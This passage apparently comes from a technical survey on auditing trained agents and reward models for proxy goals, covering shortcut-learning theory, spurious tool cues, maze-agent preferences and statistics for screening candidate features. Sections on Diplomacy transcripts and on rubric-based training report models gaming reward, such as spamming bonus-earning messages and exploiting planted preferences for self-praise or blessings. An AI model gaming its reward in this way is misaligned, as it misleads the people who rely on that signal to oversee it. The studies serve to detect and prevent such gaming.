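They present these as rediscoveries of known reward-model biases, but that goes beyond the evidence because no reward model was involved. The direction of the bias doesn't always match either. Reward models are known for favoring long responses, but long responses in the Focus part were usually rejected.

The patterns do matter for anyone using the benchmark to check a repair, because a reward model could do well on the Safety part simply by favoring apologies. This could explain some of the improvement that Movva and colleagues got by reversing labels on refusals. A better check would include polite refusals of harmless requests, where apologizing is the wrong response.

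### Starting from the reward model's scores

An auditor can also work backward from a finished reward model. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. These explanations are about the scores rather than the training data, so they directly address which features are themselves rewarded.

He et al. first train the explainer on explanations written by GPT-4o. The explainer then proposes several explanations for each pair of responses, such as "uses friendly, validating language". Another language model tests each explanation by rewriting both responses. Adding the behavior to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one should lower that score. He et al. then train the explainer to favor explanations that pass both tests.

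This feedback helped. For one reward model, 48% of the best explainer's explanations passed both tests, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for an earlier method with a fixed list of attributes. But more than half of the best explainer's explanations still failed at least one test, so an auditor should test each new explanation.

From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, the method identified six suspicious preferences, including those for padding, polished language, overly decisive wording and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. Training reward models to resist such features improved their scores on a benchmark of reward hacking, in one case from 70.2% to 78.7%. But training that same model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised its score to 76.2%, so the features He and colleagues discovered may account for only about 30% of the gain.

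### Transcripts of an agent in training

Preference pairs don't show what an agent does over a long episode. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) analyzed transcripts of a language model learning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and compete for territory. Most of the reward came from gaining and holding territory, but the agent also earned 0.02 for each message it sent during movement phases.

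The main sample was 900 transcripts from one successful training run, each about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The researchers fed these to a different language model, Gemma 3, and applied an existing sparse autoencoder to its internal activations, so they never needed access to the trained agent's network. For each of the autoencoder's roughly 262,000 features, they measured how active it was in the agent's own text and how that activity changed during training.

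A feature that becomes more common during training may be one that training reinforces. Single features were often too narrow to interpret, so a language model described them and combined similar ones into "meta-features". Yan and colleagues also had language models summarize the transcripts and propose hypotheses directly. The summaries showed broad trends, such as growing hostility toward Germany, but mostly missed details that the autoencoder detected, such as the agent speaking as Napoleon more often.

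The autoencoder also showed that the agent sent more and more duplicate messages late in training, which is unsurprising because every message earned a bonus, useful or not. But the agent also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Yan and colleagues conclude that a rewarded behavior had spread to a similar unrewarded one. The evidence comes from one run, and the agent may have become more repetitive in general. Retraining it without the message bonus would help distinguish these explanations.

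Another feature tracked whether the agent used the command that ends a phase of the game. It rose from step 6 in the successful run but stayed flat in a failed run, so it distinguished the two runs before their rewards diverged at step 9.

Yan and colleagues then tested whether the hypotheses helped people, with mixed results. Three developers of the game environment first rated hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. They judged 90% of the hypotheses from summaries and 85% of the meta-features to be worth exploring further, compared with 63% of single features.

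In a second study, 32 participants saw two short excerpts and guessed which came from later in training, first without help and then with a hypothesis such as "increases with training: aggression". Without help they were right about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Hypotheses about dividing the map into spheres of influence and about imperial role-play raised accuracy by 52 and 35 percentage points. But 10 of the 18 hypotheses lowered accuracy, including 5 of the 6 from summaries. One about diplomatic deception lowered it by 23 points, and one about fewer problems with the game's commands lowered it by 48.

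With only 277 responses spread over 18 hypotheses, the individual figures are rough. Even a true hypothesis could mislead people. For example, the agent might use foreign languages more often late in training but still only rarely. Several of the excerpt pairs for that hypothesis contained no foreign language, so someone looking for it would have been guessing from irrelevant details.

The meta-features did much better in an automated version of the test. Given a hypothesis, language models judged which excerpt was later, and 26 of the 29 meta-features significantly improved their accuracy. Neither this result nor the developers' high ratings guaranteed that a person could use the hypothesis. Yan and colleagues also cite studies in which automated descriptions of randomized networks scored about as well as descriptions of trained ones. A later section describes a stricter test, in which teams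 searched a model for an objective its makers had hidden.

A behavior that increases during training may also be useful for achieving a goal. To check this, Yan and colleagues instructed an untrained model to use ten of the behaviors they had found. Its average score rose 14%, from 38.2 to 43.7. The experiment used only ten games per condition and combined all ten behaviors, so it can't show which of them helped.

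### When the audit's own samples are confounded

The simplest way to look for features that track reward is to compare high-reward transcripts with low-reward ones. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* to find features of good reasoning. They took 1,000 high-reward responses as "good reasoning" and 1,000 low-reward responses as "bad reasoning", all from a public collection scored during reinforcement learning. They ran these responses through the language model Llama-3.1-8B and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations.

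Nagilla and colleagues measured the separation between the two groups with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they are clearly separate. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features. It was 0.79 with a selected subset, but they had chosen the subset for how well those features separated the groups in the same data. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text also did not separate the groups.

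The good and bad responses also differed in ways that had little to do with reasoning quality. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good responses and 69% of the bad ones. All of the good responses closed their reasoning section properly, compared with 83% of the bad ones. The median length was 1,211 words for good responses and 453 for bad ones. A feature that seemed to track good reasoning might therefore have tracked finished solutions instead. Nagilla and colleagues call this the solution-completeness confound.

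Simple classifiers could partly tell the groups apart, scoring above the 0.5 expected from guessing. One based on length, a closed reasoning section and a boxed answer scored 0.70, although this varied widely between subsets of the data. Another based on words and short phrases scored 0.75 on held-out data and about 0.83 in cross-validation. Removing digits and formatting cues from the text barely changed the cross-validated score. Completeness is therefore a serious confound, but the groups must also have differed in other ways, possibly in the subject or difficulty of the problems.

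A preference pair avoids part of this problem because both responses answer the same prompt. Auditors can often get the same advantage with reinforcement learning. The algorithm used here, like the one in the Diplomacy study, generates a group of attempts from the same starting point and compares their rewards. An auditor can keep only the attempts that reached a final answer, then compare high- and low-reward attempts of similar length within each group. If a feature still separates high-reward from low-reward attempts in groups the auditor hasn't used before, completeness is a much less likely explanation.

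## Which of several confounded features will the agent learn?

When several goals earn the same reward throughout training, as in CoinRun, predicting which one the agent will learn requires considering how the network learns. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two reasons a network might rely on a feature, predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how often the feature correctly indicates the label (or, for an agent, the reward) in the training data. Availability is how easily a given learner extracts and uses the feature, apart from how predictive it is.

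An auditor can measure predictivity by counting. Availability is harder to measure, but when two features are equally predictive, which one the agent learns depends only on availability and the random seed.

### When an easy feature beats a more predictive one

Hermann and colleagues built classification datasets in which they could set predictivity and availability separately. Each example had a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, a "core" value z_c and a "shortcut" value z_s. Both tended to be positive in one class and negative in the other. The predictivity of feature i is

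ρᵢ = Pr(y = sign(zᵢ)),

and it rises as the averages of the two classes, +μᵢ and −μᵢ, move apart. The core feature was right 90% of the time, and the shortcut between 50% and 90%.

The network didn't see these two numbers directly. Its input was a list of 100 numbers,

x = a_s w_s z_s + a_c w_c z_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. Raising a_s relative to a_c makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without changing how often it is right. In other experiments, Hermann and colleagues made a feature less available by scrambling it with layers of a random network.

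Even an ideal classifier would rely somewhat on an imperfect shortcut, so the shortcut bias is defined as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's. When the two features were equally predictive, networks favored the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they favored it even though it was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones.

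Size alone can make a feature more available. In one test, each image contained a circle and a square whose colors encoded the values of two features. A standard image network relied too much on the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. Likewise, with photographs of birds, the network relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, and it classified birds better when the researchers shrank the background or removed its color. In CoinRun, the end wall covers far more of the screen than the coin does. If agents learn the way these classifiers do, the wall's size would make "go to the wall" the more available goal.

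Hermann and colleagues also analyzed a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common nonlinear type. According to their formula, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core feature when

a_s μ_s > a_c μ_c.

A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28, and 85% to μ = 1.04. So if the core feature is right 90% of the time, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time needs only 1.24 times its amplification to have more influence. A shortcut that is right 60% of the time (μ = 0.25) needs about five times. The derivation assumes that examples within a class differ very little and uses an approximation of the ReLU formula, so these figures are only a rough guide to real networks.

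### Counting the bits needed to learn a feature

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) measured extractability, which is close to availability, for language models. They trained a probe, a classifier that detects whether a feature is present in a text, and calculated its minimum description length. This is the number of bits needed to send the correct labels and the probe to someone who already has the texts.

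Encoding a label takes −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability the probe gave the correct label. If the probe gives two possible labels equal probability, encoding the correct one takes 1 bit. If it gives the correct label a probability of 99%, encoding takes about 0.014 bits. When a feature is easy to extract, the probe soon gives the correct labels high probability, so the total number of bits stays small.

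Cruz and colleagues then trained GPT-2, an early language model, by reinforcement learning to continue film reviews. The model earned reward for positive text if the prompt had a target feature and for negative text if it didn't. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating. In training, the two features were either both present or both absent, except in a share p of prompts, which had only the spurious feature. Here p has the same role as α. The target feature never appeared alone until the test.

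With p = 0, training gave the model no reason to prefer either feature. The researchers compared tasks by the ratio

MDL(spurious) / MDL(target),

which is high when the target is the easier of the two to extract. Reward on test prompts with only one of the features rose with this ratio, and the correlation was statistically significant. When the target was easiest to extract, the model used it even without exceptions in training.

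Harder targets required more exceptions before the model stopped responding to the spurious feature alone. Across three tasks with increasingly hard targets, the required share of exceptions was 1%, 5% and 50%. This large range, for one model and one training method, is another reason not to apply one task's threshold for α to another.

The measure predicted the model's behavior less well when only the target was present. In most tasks, more exceptions didn't lead the model to use the target in those cases. The model may have learned to treat prompts with only the spurious feature as a separate case, without learning that the target was what mattered. In the task with the hardest target, the model seems to have learned at high values of p to write negative text whatever the prompt. Cruz and colleagues also excluded training runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, and tested only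 one pair of features at a time.

### What 108 maze agents preferred

Brown and Young tested which features agents pursue after training on goals that combine a color with a shape. Their agents moved through 8 × 8 mazes, earning 1 point for reaching a goal object, such as a red cross, and losing 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. The goal in that example was always both red and a cross, so its color and shape were perfectly confounded.

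The researchers trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colors and four shapes. They then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different red or black goal, which gave 96 agents with two stages of training. The main analysis covered all 108 agents. Each agent faced 276 test environments, one for every pair of 24 objects. These objects included a color and two shapes that no agent had seen. In each environment, the agent played 100 mazes containing both objects, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first.

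The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modeled the choice between objects A and B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B))).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. This figure measures how coherent the agents' preferences were, not how well anyone could have predicted them from the agents' training.

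Shape usually outweighed color, but this is only a rough rule, since crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest. Training an agent on one feature could also change how much it valued another feature it had never been rewarded for.

Agents trained in two stages still valued the first goal after the second stage, even when the two goals shared no feature. When the goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more strongly and learned less about the new feature. Suppose an agent trains on red crosses and then on red rings. It already values red, so it learns to value the ring shape less than it would have if the crosses had been a different color. Reversing the order of the stages could noticeably change the agent's final preferences.

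An auditor who examines only the last stage of training can therefore miss a proxy that the agent learned in an earlier stage. The feature may not appear in the last stage at all. This matters for language models, which usually go through several stages with different data and rewards.

The study used one type of network, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent. The tests with yellow lines and gems showed that a new seed can reverse an agent's preference, so the overall patterns are more reliable than any single agent's results.

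### Predicting preferences from an agent's training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict these preferences without looking at the finished agent. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a list w of 10 numbers and simulates how training would change them. Let φ be a list of ones and zeros that marks an object's color and shape. The object's value is

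v(φ) = φ · S w,

where S is a table of numbers describing how strongly each feature is learned and how features affect one another. When the goal is the only object in the maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is

Π = e^v / (1 + e^v).

For each stage of training, the program adjusts w in small steps to increase

J = Π + τ h(Π).

h(Π) is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest when reaching and missing the goal are equally likely. The constant τ keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect. Each stage starts with the values of w from the end of the previous stage, so early goals can affect w in later stages.

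The adjustments stop when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. Until then, the value of any other object φ′ changes in proportion to its similarity to the goal, measured by φ′ · SSᵀφ. In the fitted table, a cross, red and a diamond have similarities with themselves of 8.9, 4.5 and 3.5. For an agent trained only on red crosses, these numbers imply a value of about 0.57 for a blue cross and −0.94 for a red diamond. An agent choosing between them should pick the blue cross about 82% of the time.

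S, τ and the starting value of w amount to 57 numbers, which the researchers fitted to the choices of 298 agents, including some trained with a distracting object in the maze. They measured error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and observed frequencies match exactly. The method had a lower error than random guessing and four modified versions of the method, both when fitted to all the agents and when a quarter of the training histories were held out. It also did better in two harder tests, where the researchers fitted it to agents with one stage of training to predict the preferences of agents with two, and fitted it to agents trained without distractors to predict those of agents trained with them.

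A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well. The order clearly affected some agents, but it accounted for little of the overall variation, and the method may not capture its effect properly. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, so it would fail for an agent that pursued crosses only when they were red.

### Cues that set off a tool

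The confounded features in these mazes belonged to the goal itself, but *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied cues that had nothing to do with the task. The researchers trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 math problems, which usually call for running Python code, and rewarded it for correct final answers. In each training run, they added one cue to every question of one kind and to none of the other.

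They then tested the model on the same math problems with and without a cue that had accompanied factual questions in training. The difference in how often the model searched the web shows the effect of the cue.

| Cue added to factual questions in training | Increase in searches on DeepMath problems (percentage points) | Increase in searches on GSM8K problems (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A label that looks like a web index entry | 19.9 | 39.2 |
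| The tag "reference" | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| An instruction to put the answer in tags | 21.7 | 9.5 |

DeepMath supplied the math problems for training, while GSM8K is a separate set of school problems. In the most extreme case, the web index label raised the share of searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy on those problems was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so someone checking only final answers would hardly have noticed the change.

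The same procedure failed to produce needless Python calls. Yang and colleagues added cues that suggest programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the math problems in training. On factual questions, these cues barely changed how often the model ran code, probably because the model never learned to use Python well. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on math problems stayed between 45% and 50%.

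The researchers then swapped the cues to test whether their meaning mattered. Pairing programming cues with the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search. Pairing search-related cues with the math problems didn't increase needless Python calls. In these experiments, a strong effect required both a tool the model had learned to use and a cue whose meaning suited that tool.

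If competence predicts which cues an agent learns, a cue may become more dangerous as the agent improves. But the evidence that competence matters is thin, because the study compared one tool that the model learned to use with one that it didn't, and the two differ in many other ways. A better test would be to train the model until it also uses Python well, then check whether the programming cues start to work.

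Yang and colleagues also weakened the correlation between the instruction about answer tags and factual questions. When 100%, 90% and 80% of the training questions with the instruction were factual, the instruction increased searches on DeepMath problems by 21.7, 12.1 and 11.7 points. At 70%, the increase was zero, and it stayed small at 60% and 50%. It took a larger share of exceptions to remove this cue's effect than to change the behavior of most of the game agents, perhaps because a needless search often doesn't reduce the reward. The sharp drop below 80% was measured with one cue and one training run per setting, so it may not apply to other cues.

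### Rewarded behavior that the model never discovered

A model can't learn to pursue something it never tries. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a reward to see whether a language model would exploit them. Their experiment involves a misspecified reward rather than a confounded feature, but it shows how much exploration can matter even when a behavior earns a large reward.

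One AI judge scored each response against a list of criteria. Another checked for a planted preference, and the reward was

J_biased = J_unbiased + 0.5b,

where b is 1 if the response had the preferred property and 0 otherwise. The four planted preferences were for certain words, a specific format, phrases of blessing and self-praise. The researchers tested each one on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

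The model exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations. It never exploited the preference for blessings when following instructions or the preference for the specific format when answering health questions. It exploited each preference on the other task, so it was capable of both. Wang and colleagues suggest that the behavior was too rare in those settings for the model to discover, though longer training might have changed this.

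For the other six combinations, they calculated the odds ratio between having the preferred property and doing the task well during the first 60 steps of training, before any exploitation began. A ratio above 1 means the two tend to go together.

| Task | Planted preference | Early odds ratio | Training step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
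| Following instructions | Specific format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, the model took longer to exploit properties that were less common in good responses. This may be because ordinary training makes a behavior more frequent if it accompanies good work, which gives the model more chances to discover the extra reward. The pattern is based on only six cases, but an auditor can use early training logs to calculate how common a property is in good responses.

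Most of the behaviors spread quickly once discovered, but the format spread more slowly, probably because it was hard to produce. When the researchers directly asked the model for each property, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. It is therefore worth checking separately how easily an agent can detect a feature and how easily it can perform a behavior.

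### Two theories of feature preference

Two theories from 2026 try to explain why networks favor some features. One is based on data compression and the other on learning speed.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. A rule p that uses a particular feature has a total cost of

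L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of bits per label wasted by using p instead of the best possible predictions. A simple rule wins when N is small. A more complex and accurate rule overtakes it at

N* = [L(complex) − L(simple)] / [D(simple) − D(complex)].

Suppose that "go to the coin" takes 1,000 more bits to describe than "go to the end" and is always right, while the simpler rule is wrong for 1% of examples. The simpler rule then wastes 0.081 bits per example, so the coin rule overtakes it after about 12,000 examples. If the simpler rule is wrong for only 0.1%, this takes about 88,000 examples. If it is never wrong, the denominator is zero and the coin rule never overtakes it. The formula has the same structure as the one Elliott and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning,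 which divides a difference in complexity by a difference in performance.

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues used images of handwritten digits that also had a color and a watermark. They estimated L for each feature by training networks on images in which only that feature predicted the label, then adding up the excess loss before the network had learned it. They calculated the dataset sizes at which the switches should occur, then trained ordinary networks on datasets of many sizes. Across different levels of noise and complexity, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The networks moved gradually from one feature to the next, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

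The theory also implies that more data does not always help. The watermarks were hard to learn because the network had to memorize many patterns, but they predicted the labels better than the digits did. The networks relied on the digits, as intended, when they had a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermarks when they had more. An auditor should therefore keep a complicated candidate on the list if it predicts reward better than the intended goal does, which can happen when the reward is noisy.

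Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, start from the speed of learning. The neural tangent kernel, K, records how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In a very wide network, training removes the error along each eigenvector vᵢ of K at its own rate:

remaining error after time t = e^(−ηλᵢt) × initial error,

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the eigenvalue. Suppose one feature has ten times the eigenvalue of another. By the time training has removed 90% of the error along the faster direction, it has removed only about 21% along the slower one.

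For linear networks, Lim and colleagues prove that features shared by large clusters of examples tend to have large eigenvalues. If 95% of the waterbirds in a dataset are photographed over water, the background forms such clusters and the network learns it early. They turn this into an availability score for a set of labels g:

A(K, g) = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖),

which is high when g lies along the directions the network learns fastest. On photographs of birds and celebrities, labels based on the shortcut scored higher than the true labels. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by looking at what trained networks predicted. A cleaner result came from digits with a small patch in one corner, where enlarging the patch raised its score.

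The theories predict that when two features are equally predictive, the network will favor the one that is easier to learn. They differ on what happens after long training. According to the compression theory, a network given enough data eventually favors the more predictive feature. Lim and colleagues find that in linear networks a shortcut can keep a large influence even after training has converged, because examples within each cluster vary. In Hermann and colleagues' theory, linear networks have no availability bias, but the theory assumes that this variation is very small, which explains the apparent conflict between the two results.

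How quickly a network learns a feature doesn't always predict how much that feature influences the final network. In the linear theory, a stronger signal makes a feature faster to learn but can reduce its final weight. Lim and colleagues also acknowledge that their score can miss a shortcut when the true labels are tied to a stronger shortcut.

### Preferences depend on the network

A feature's availability depends on both the feature and the learner. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a simple multilayer network. The features were parity rules, in which the label depends on whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd number of ones. Using more bits makes a rule less available, and flipping some labels makes it less predictive.

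The transformer was less affected by noisy labels but more likely to fail on long rules. The simple network would therefore be more likely than the transformer to learn a complicated but reliable feature, and less likely to learn a simple but unreliable one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings.

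Paren also gave both networks five easy rules that were each right 60% of the time and one harder rule that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both networks did not learn to use the perfect rule once it involved 10 or more bits, unless the easy rules were extremely short. They still got almost every training example right, so high training accuracy did not show that they had learned the perfect rule.

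The compression theory assumes that the network has time to find the best rule. With a fixed number of training steps, giving the transformer more varied data could stop it from learning a rule it had learned from a smaller dataset. When Paren increased the number of steps along with the data, the transformer could generally learn longer rules, as the theory suggests.

### What an auditor can use before training

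Some of these predictors require only data, some require other trained networks, and some require the agent itself.

| Predictor | What the auditor needs | When it is usable |
|---|---|---|
| Predictivity | The training data or generator | Before training |
| Share of the input a feature takes up | Sample inputs | Before training |
| Description length with a probe (Cruz and colleagues) | The pretrained model and examples labeled for the feature | Before fine-tuning |
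| Kernel availability score (Lim and colleagues) | The network's starting weights and labels for each candidate | Before training, in principle |
| Compression switching point (Marty and colleagues) | Data that isolate each feature, and networks trained on them | Before training the agent |
| Latent policy gradients (Brown and Young) | Many similar agents whose preferences are known | Before training a new agent |
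| Early odds ratio (Wang and colleagues) | Logs from the first training steps | During training |
| Competence with a tool (Yang and colleagues) | Accuracy curves from training | During or after training |
| Choices between pairs of objects (Brown and Young) | The trained agent | After training |

The description-length probe is probably the most practical choice for language models, because the pretrained model already exists. A game-playing agent usually starts from random weights, but even these can help predict which feature it will learn. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which image networks usually favored whichever of two equally predictive features was easier to read from the untrained network.

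Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, and the studies of agents used small mazes or planted cues. An auditor can reasonably rank an easy, highly predictive feature above an obscure one. If two candidates score about the same, keeping both would be better than trusting the ranking.

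## Which candidates deserve a costly test?

An audit can produce dozens of candidate proxies, and a decorrelation test for one of them may require new levels, a modified game or many hours of play. The auditor therefore has to shorten the list and decide what to test first. One way is to merge candidates that predict the same behavior, drop those the agent could not have learned, run quick checks on the rest, and rank the remaining candidates by probability, harm and the effort needed to test them. Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, mostly for other purposes.

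### Shortening the list

To merge candidates, the auditor writes down what each one predicts in every test the project has the resources to run. If two candidates make the same predictions in all of these tests, none of the tests can separate them, and they should share an entry. For example, "go to the coin" and "go to the round yellow thing" are one candidate in a game where nothing else is round and yellow.

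Whether to merge two candidates also depends on what the auditor has to decide. "Move right" and "move to the wall" predict different behavior if the wall moves, but the remedy for both is to train with coins in other places. An auditor who only needs to know whether to retrain the agent can merge them, but one who needs to predict what the agent will do in levels without an end wall has to keep them separate. Merging also affects the ranking, because two candidates with probabilities of 40% and 30% become one with 70%.

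The next step is to discard candidates that the agent can't perceive. In Capture the Flag, "go to the right of the map" is a weak candidate because each player's view turns with the player, though a network with memory might keep track of its own turns. If in doubt, the auditor can train a probe to see whether the agent's activations contain the feature.

Even if the agent can't act on a candidate, the auditor should discard the candidate only if it predicts no difference in the agent's actions. A goal can be impossible to achieve and still drive behavior. The Keys and Chests agent, for example, sometimes chased the key icons in its inventory display. A feature that the agent can't change, such as the type of wall in a maze, can also determine which goal it pursues.

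Low-effort checks use data the auditor already has, such as the agent's training score and levels in the training sample that distinguish the candidate from the intended goal. For text, the auditor can make edits like those in UNMASK's verification stage. A check that shows no effect usually justifies lowering a candidate's probability but not removing the candidate.

### False discoveries

If an auditor screens many features, some will seem to track reward purely by chance. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of eight tests at the usual 5% threshold. If none of the effects is real, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34. Testing all 780 pairs of forty features at the same threshold would produce about 39 false positives.

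Chung and colleagues built Slice Finder, a program that looks for slices on which a classifier does badly. Each slice is a combination of recorded properties, such as "education = doctorate". The program treats a slice S as a hypothesis, namely that the classifier's average loss ψ is higher in S than in the rest of the data, S′. The difference has to be statistically significant, and the effect size also has to exceed a chosen threshold:

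φ = √2 (ψ(S) − ψ(S′)) / √(σ_S² + σ_S′²),

where σ² is the variance of the losses. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. For a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, the effect size was 0.33 for people with doctorates and −0.05 for people who had only finished high school.

Effect size is especially important for an auditor who can generate environments, because almost any correlation becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample. A correlation has to be about 0.14 to pass the 5% threshold with 200 levels, but only 0.006 with 100,000 levels, and a feature that weakly correlated is hardly worth testing.

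There are three common ways to correct for the number of tests. Here m is the number of tests and α is the error rate the auditor will accept, not the share of distinguishing levels, which is also written α. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if the feature has no real connection with reward.

- The Bonferroni correction accepts a feature if p ≤ α/m. This keeps the probability of even one false discovery at or below α.
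- The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most kα/m, and accepts the first k features. This keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted features at or below α, provided the tests are independent.
- α-investing tests features one at a time and pays for each test out of a budget called wealth, which typically starts at α(1 − α). The auditor chooses a threshold αⱼ for test j. If p ≤ αⱼ, the auditor accepts the feature and the wealth grows by α. Otherwise it shrinks by αⱼ/(1 − αⱼ). Testing stops when the wealth runs out.

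Suppose eight features have p-values of 0.0004, 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.04, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and α is 5%. Without correction, the auditor would accept five. The Bonferroni limit is 0.00625, so only two pass. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four, because the fourth value is below 4 × 0.00625 = 0.025. The result of α-investing depends on the order of the tests. If the auditor stakes as much as possible each time, up to 5%, and tests the features in the order listed, the procedure accepts five. In the reverse order, the first failure uses up all the wealth, so the procedure accepts none.

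*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) compared multiple-testing corrections in simulations with 4 to 64 hypotheses. Bonferroni made the fewest false discoveries, but its power, the share of real effects it found, fell quickly as the number of hypotheses grew. Benjamini–Hochberg had more power than Bonferroni and a lower error rate than no correction.

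Chung and colleagues found that, on the income data, Benjamini–Hochberg and α-investing had more power than Bonferroni, and α-investing identified slices slightly more accurately than the other two. Chung and colleagues describe Bonferroni as conservative, which fits the simulations, but they also say it has a high false-discovery rate, which doesn't fit them.

α-investing suits an audit mainly because the auditor doesn't have to know the number of tests in advance, and can add new candidates while reading code, looking at clusters and watching the agent play. But the method works best when the most likely candidates are tested first. Slice Finder starts with the slices that have the simplest descriptions and, among those, tests the largest first. That order may work badly for finding a proxy, because the levels that expose it could make up only 1% of training. It would be better to order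 candidates by how suspicious they seem before looking at their p-values.

Slice Finder also drops slices with small effects before testing the rest on the same data. This weakens the statistical guarantee, because slices that pass the effect-size filter by luck will tend to have small p-values too. Testing on separate data avoids the problem, but splitting a dataset to get it reduces power. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a test on the full data had a power of 0.99. When they split the data in half and required a significant result in both halves, power fell to 0.76. An auditor with a generator can avoid this loss by producing new levels for the test.

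After the screening, the auditor will want to focus on the most important features. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the tests are independent, any subset chosen without regard to the p-values has the same limit on its expected share of false discoveries as the full set. The auditor can therefore pick the features that would do the most harm and keep that limit, as long as they judge harm separately from the strength of the correlation.

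These corrections apply to claims about everything the generator could produce. An auditor who has logged every level in a fixed training set doesn't need them for claims about that set, because the agent can learn even its chance correlations.

### Choosing a test by expected information

The auditor estimates the probability that the agent learned each remaining candidate. The starting points are the candidate's predictivity, its availability, and evidence from similar agents, such as Brown and Young's finding that shape usually outweighed color. These estimates will be rough, but they let the auditor compare tests.

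Expected information gain is the amount by which a test should reduce uncertainty, on average. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) traces the idea to a 1956 paper by Lindley. Uncertainty here is the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of candidate i. The expected information gain of a test with possible outcomes o is

H(before) − Σ P(o) H(after o).

If every candidate predicts exactly one outcome, this simplifies to −Σ P(o) log₂ P(o), the entropy of the outcomes. A test is then most informative when it divides the probability evenly among many outcomes.

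In a hypothetical case, a CoinRun agent may have learned to move right (probability 0.4), go to the end wall (0.3), go to the coin (0.2) or go to any yellow object (0.1). The uncertainty across these four goals is 1.85 bits. The auditor can move the coin to the middle of the level, or leave it at the end and color it red. A third test, moving the coin and the wall separately, takes more work because it requires changing how the game builds levels.

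| Test | Candidates it separates | Information (bits) | Cost | Bits per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the coin | "Right" and "wall" from "coin" and "yellow" | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Recolor the coin | "Yellow" from the rest | 0.47 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Move coin and wall separately | "Right", "wall", and "coin" with "yellow" | 1.57 | 3 | 0.52 |

Moving the coin comes first because it provides the most information for the resources it uses. Recoloring provides less because one outcome has a 90% probability.

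Choosing the best next test doesn't always minimize the total expected cost. Suppose the auditor has to identify the goal exactly. If they move the coin first, there is a 70% chance they will still need the third test and a 30% chance they will need to recolor the coin, so the expected cost is 1 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.4. If they start with the third test, it is 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.3. The program described in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) has the same limitation. It proposes environments to the designer of a reward function, choosing whichever should reveal most about the reward the designer really wants, but it looks only one step ahead to keep the calculation manageable.

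### Noise and mixed goals

The calculation assumes that the agent has exactly one of the listed goals and that each test gives a clear answer, but either assumption could be wrong.

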